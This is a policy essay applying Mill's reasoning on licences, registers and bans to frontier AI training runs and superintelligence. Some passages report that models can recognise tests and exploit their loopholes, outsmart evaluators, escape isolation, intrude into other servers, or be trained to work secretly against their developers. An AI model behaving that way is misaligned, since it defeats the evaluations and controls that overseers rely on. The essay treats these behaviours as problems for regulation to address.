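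| Share of dangerous runs refused | Licence beats no control if *H* is above | Licence beats a ban if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6*V* | 220*V* |
| 40% | 12*V* | 74*V* |
| 10% | 49*V* | 49*V* |

In the bottom row, the authority refuses dangerous runs no more often than safe ones, so a licence is never the best choice. The state should leave developers alone if the harm is less than 49 times the value of a safe run, and ban the runs if it is more.

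When the possible harm is enormous, a ban can be better than a licence even if the licensing authority is fairly accurate. With an 80% success rate, for example, a ban is better if one disaster would outweigh the benefits of 220 useful runs. This calculation leaves out administrative costs and assumes that nobody evades the law.

### Can officials judge a model before it exists?

An official who must approve a training run has no model to test, whereas a driving examiner can watch the applicant drive. The Foundation for American Innovation made this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have exempted developers from some of its duties if they certified before training began, under penalty of perjury, that their model was safe. The foundation replied that it is not always possible to know a model's capabilities in advance, and that the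 law should require certification no earlier than deployment.

Before training, officials can still examine how the developer will isolate the model, who can stop the run, how well the company protects its parameters from theft, and whether it has fixed earlier failures. The foundation accepted that security duties of this kind should arguably apply before any large run. Mill's licensing authority similarly judges the keeper of a public house without having to predict which customer will start a fight. A licence granted before training can therefore certify the conditions of the run, but not the safety of the finished model.

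Officials can also divide the decision into stages. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from the Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, proposes that developers seek permission for a high-risk model, then train a minimal version and submit it to outside evaluators. A small model is an imperfect guide to a larger one, which may have new abilities. But if officials also tested copies of the model that the developer saved during the main training run, they would never have to predict its abilities far ahead.

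Testing has become less reliable, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also reports in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that some models can now outsmart the people testing them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. An authority will therefore refuse a smaller share of dangerous runs, and the drop will probably be largest for the most capable models.

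Outsiders also depend on what developers show them, and Brundage et al. (2026) found that they lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. OpenAI took a step towards correcting this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four independent evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved copies of models, source code and training data.

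One of the four, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it. The evidence about training is especially useful because it comes partly from training data and records of staff interventions, which a model cannot make look better by recognising a test. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. Zvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A licensing authority could demand fuller access by law, but it would still need experts who could interpret the evidence.

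### An ordinary large training run

Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations to produce a model somewhat better than the one it already sells. Evaluators know roughly what to expect because they have studied the earlier model. People can usually detect and repair the most likely harms, such as intrusions into other companies' servers. If the company wanted to publish the model's parameters, the state could require more tests first, since it could not recall the copies afterwards.

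A lighter measure therefore has a good chance of working, and it could follow the model of Mill's poison register. Before each large run, the developer would tell an authority how much training compute it expected to use, what the model was for and how it would isolate the model. An independent evaluator could take the place of the witness in Mill's scheme.

Mill wanted a record of every sale of poison. New York's register of large AI developers partly resembles this, but it lists companies, so a closer equivalent would record every large training run. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027.

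Disclosure can also help a legislature decide whether it needs a stricter law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as the purpose of California's SB 53. Under that law, developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. But publishing a plan for isolating a model does not stop the model from escaping. Legislatures should therefore require secure isolation and penalise developers who breach that requirement, even if nobody gets hurt.

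The state can still stop a particular run without licensing all of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes binding standards for a handful of well-resourced developers, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the standards failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt development, internal use or release. The burden of persuasion would then fall on the government rather than on the developer, as it does under a licence. Going to court is better when most runs are safe. But a large run can finish within weeks, so the government would need notice well before it began.

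### A developer with a record of incidents

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. Mill would restrict someone who turns violent when drunk only after a conviction, so he would presumably want a court, or a regulator that had heard the company's defence, to find against it before the state imposed a special restriction.

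The number of reported incidents would be a poor basis for that finding. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions by reviewing its own test runs, and a company that did no such review would have reported none. If a few reports were enough to bring a developer under stricter control, developers would have a reason to avoid reviewing their test runs.

Mill's phrase "connivance or incapacity" is a better standard for restricting a developer. It might cover a developer that conceals an incident, leaves a known weakness unrepaired, or breaks the isolation rule again after a warning. For perhaps three years, the authority could then require that developer to get approval for each large run and admit monitors who could stop it. A competitor with a clean record could do the same run after giving notice.

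A licence works better here than it would for developers in general because officials can use past failures to decide what to inspect. If a company's agents twice escaped through a badly configured network, officials can start by inspecting the network.

The restriction should also cover what the company does with its models after training. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer as a whole rather than each model, partly because a model's dangers also depend on the software around it and the computation it uses after training. If a company's models kept escaping control during tests, a permit that covered only its training runs would add little safety.

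Banning one company from all large runs would be like withdrawing the keeper's licence. It would be reasonable only if the company could not or would not correct its failures.

### An attempt at superintelligence

Nobody can compare a planned superintelligence with a predecessor of similar ability, and the finished system might be better than any earlier model at recognising when it is being tested. If people lost control of it, they might be unable to reverse the outcome. A register would not help much, since it deters people through the threat of later punishment. If an authority refused permission and the developer appealed, the judges would hear experts disagree and have no reliable way to choose between them.

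Mill's comments on poisons don't support a ban by themselves, because superintelligence might have excellent uses, such as curing diseases. But his preference for a register of poison sales assumes that the state can trace the poisoner afterwards, and a poisoner usually kills few people. If the state can show a definite risk, his reasoning could therefore allow a ban on attempts at superintelligence, even though it doesn't allow a ban on useful poisons.

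A ban would need a definition that developers can follow. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) discusses proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve how AI is built. He asks whether a company would break the rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting the agent run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but supporters of a ban still need to answer his question, especially if violations could mean 20 years in prison. A legislature could keep the criminal ban for clear cases and require advance approval for doubtful ones. Lorica finds it more practical to make companies evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors, though he asks who would set the standard.

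The law would also have to apply before release. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and society would face a sudden jump in capability when the models came out. This argument counts against bans that block release but let developers keep training.

The Sanders and Casar bill would make the ban permanent, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift it once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Mill's principle favours a ban that can be lifted, because its only justification is preventing harm, which no longer applies if the danger passes. A permanent ban also gives researchers less reason to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

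Supporters of a permanent ban can reply that Congress may repeal any law, and that companies would spend years pressing officials to declare the condition met. That pressure is a serious worry if one agency can end the ban, but a legislature could have independent scientists assess the evidence and require itself to vote on their report. Without such a procedure, a permanent ban could survive long after the danger had gone because Congress was busy or divided.

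### Who has to prove what?

Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof lies with those who oppose liberty. Applied to AI, this means the state must show that a type of training run creates a definite risk to others before restricting it, rather than require developers to prove that every new run is harmless before they start.

Once the state has shown that a type of run is dangerous, it can reasonably require a developer to show that its own run is an exception. The developer chose the activity and has most of the evidence. Driving tests work in a similar way. Everyone knows that incompetent driving kills people, so the state can require each applicant to pass a test without first proving that applicant incompetent.

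Developers' statements can help the state meet its part of the burden. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. This is a personal judgement about AI in general, not a measurement of the risk from any particular training run. Still, a company whose chief executive holds that view has little reason to object when officials ask for evidence that its next system is safe.

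Proof of safety can't mean certainty, because nobody can prove that an aircraft will never crash. For failures that people can survive, repeated trials give a useful estimate of the failure rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, an observer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce *n* trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure suggest a rate below 1%, and 30,000 suggest a rate below 1 in 10,000.

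This method is much less useful for superintelligence. People might not survive even one real failure, and success in laboratory trials means little if the system can detect that it is in a laboratory. The evidence would have to come largely from less capable systems, whose failures people could survive, and from an understanding of why the system behaves as it does. Experts have not agreed on how much of that evidence would be enough. A legislature that makes safety the condition for lifting a ban should therefore say who will judge the evidence and by what standard, or the condition may be impossible to meet.

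### What would stop officials abusing a licence?

Even where a licence is the right instrument, officials could use it to reward friends and punish critics. The Cato Institute complains that the American government can already penalise an AI company without following rules set in advance or publishing its reasoning. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise the use of laws written for other purposes and call for a new expert agency. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also calls for a statutory agency, with remedies proportionate to the problem, so that officials do not have to rely on emergency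 controls and private pressure.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article in the legal journal Just Security, that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, a licence could have enforceable conditions, since an auditor could confirm that a developer had isolated its model as it promised. For licensing to be fair, the law must also let outsiders check the licensing authority, which could audit every company perfectly and still refuse a licence because of a grudge. Published criteria, deadlines, appeals and expiry dates would help.

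Without published criteria, a developer can't know how to qualify for a licence and a court can't tell whether a refusal was fair. Dean Ball predicted in *What Should Be Done* that officials would refuse every request for general release until they had a safety standard to rely on. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would give the new department's secretary sole authority to set and update the criteria for advanced AI. Some flexibility is necessary because technical standards fixed in a statute soon go out of date, as the Foundation for American Innovation argues in its assessment of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. A statute could instead name the dangers that justify refusal and require the authority to publish its technical standards and give notice before changing them.

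Writing the criteria will be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. It also warns that some of the evaluations and audits people want to require depend on methods that do not yet exist.

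A deadline keeps an authority from banning a training run by never answering. Glod notes that Mill thought officials could veto any decree by not carrying it out. But the law also has to say what happens when the authority misses the deadline. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory government evaluations of the most capable models. The evaluators would "not … approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a developer could release its model if the evaluators did not finish in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on whether the agency had enough staff.

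Suppose an agency can review ten applications a month and receives twelve. If a missed deadline counts as approval, one application in six gets through without a complete review. If it counts as refusal, 24 developers are waiting after a year although nobody has found anything wrong with their plans. The best rule depends on the danger. A training run similar to earlier ones could go ahead once the deadline passed. An unprecedented one would have to wait, but its developer could ask a court to order a decision.

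Appeals require written reasons and a judge who can see the evidence, in private if some of it is secret. Mark and Scher say that if courts treat a licence as a restraint on speech, the government bears the burden of justifying each refusal. A law that required developers to prove their systems safe might then fail in court, even if Mill's reasoning supported it. This risk is smaller for training, because training is less likely than published research to count as speech.

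Licences should expire so that officials can revise the conditions as models change. The licensing law should also expire unless the legislature renews it. Otherwise, developers would still need permission even if the danger that justified the law turned out to be small.

Ball makes a more basic objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for a single licensing body to understand, and that such a body would hold too much power over a technology the whole economy uses. His argument is strong against a licence that covers everything a model might do, but weaker against one that covers only isolation, theft and loss of control in unprecedented training runs, and leaves fraud to the police and medical advice to the health authorities. Mill's licence for public houses was similarly narrow, and gave the authorities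 no say over what people drank at home.
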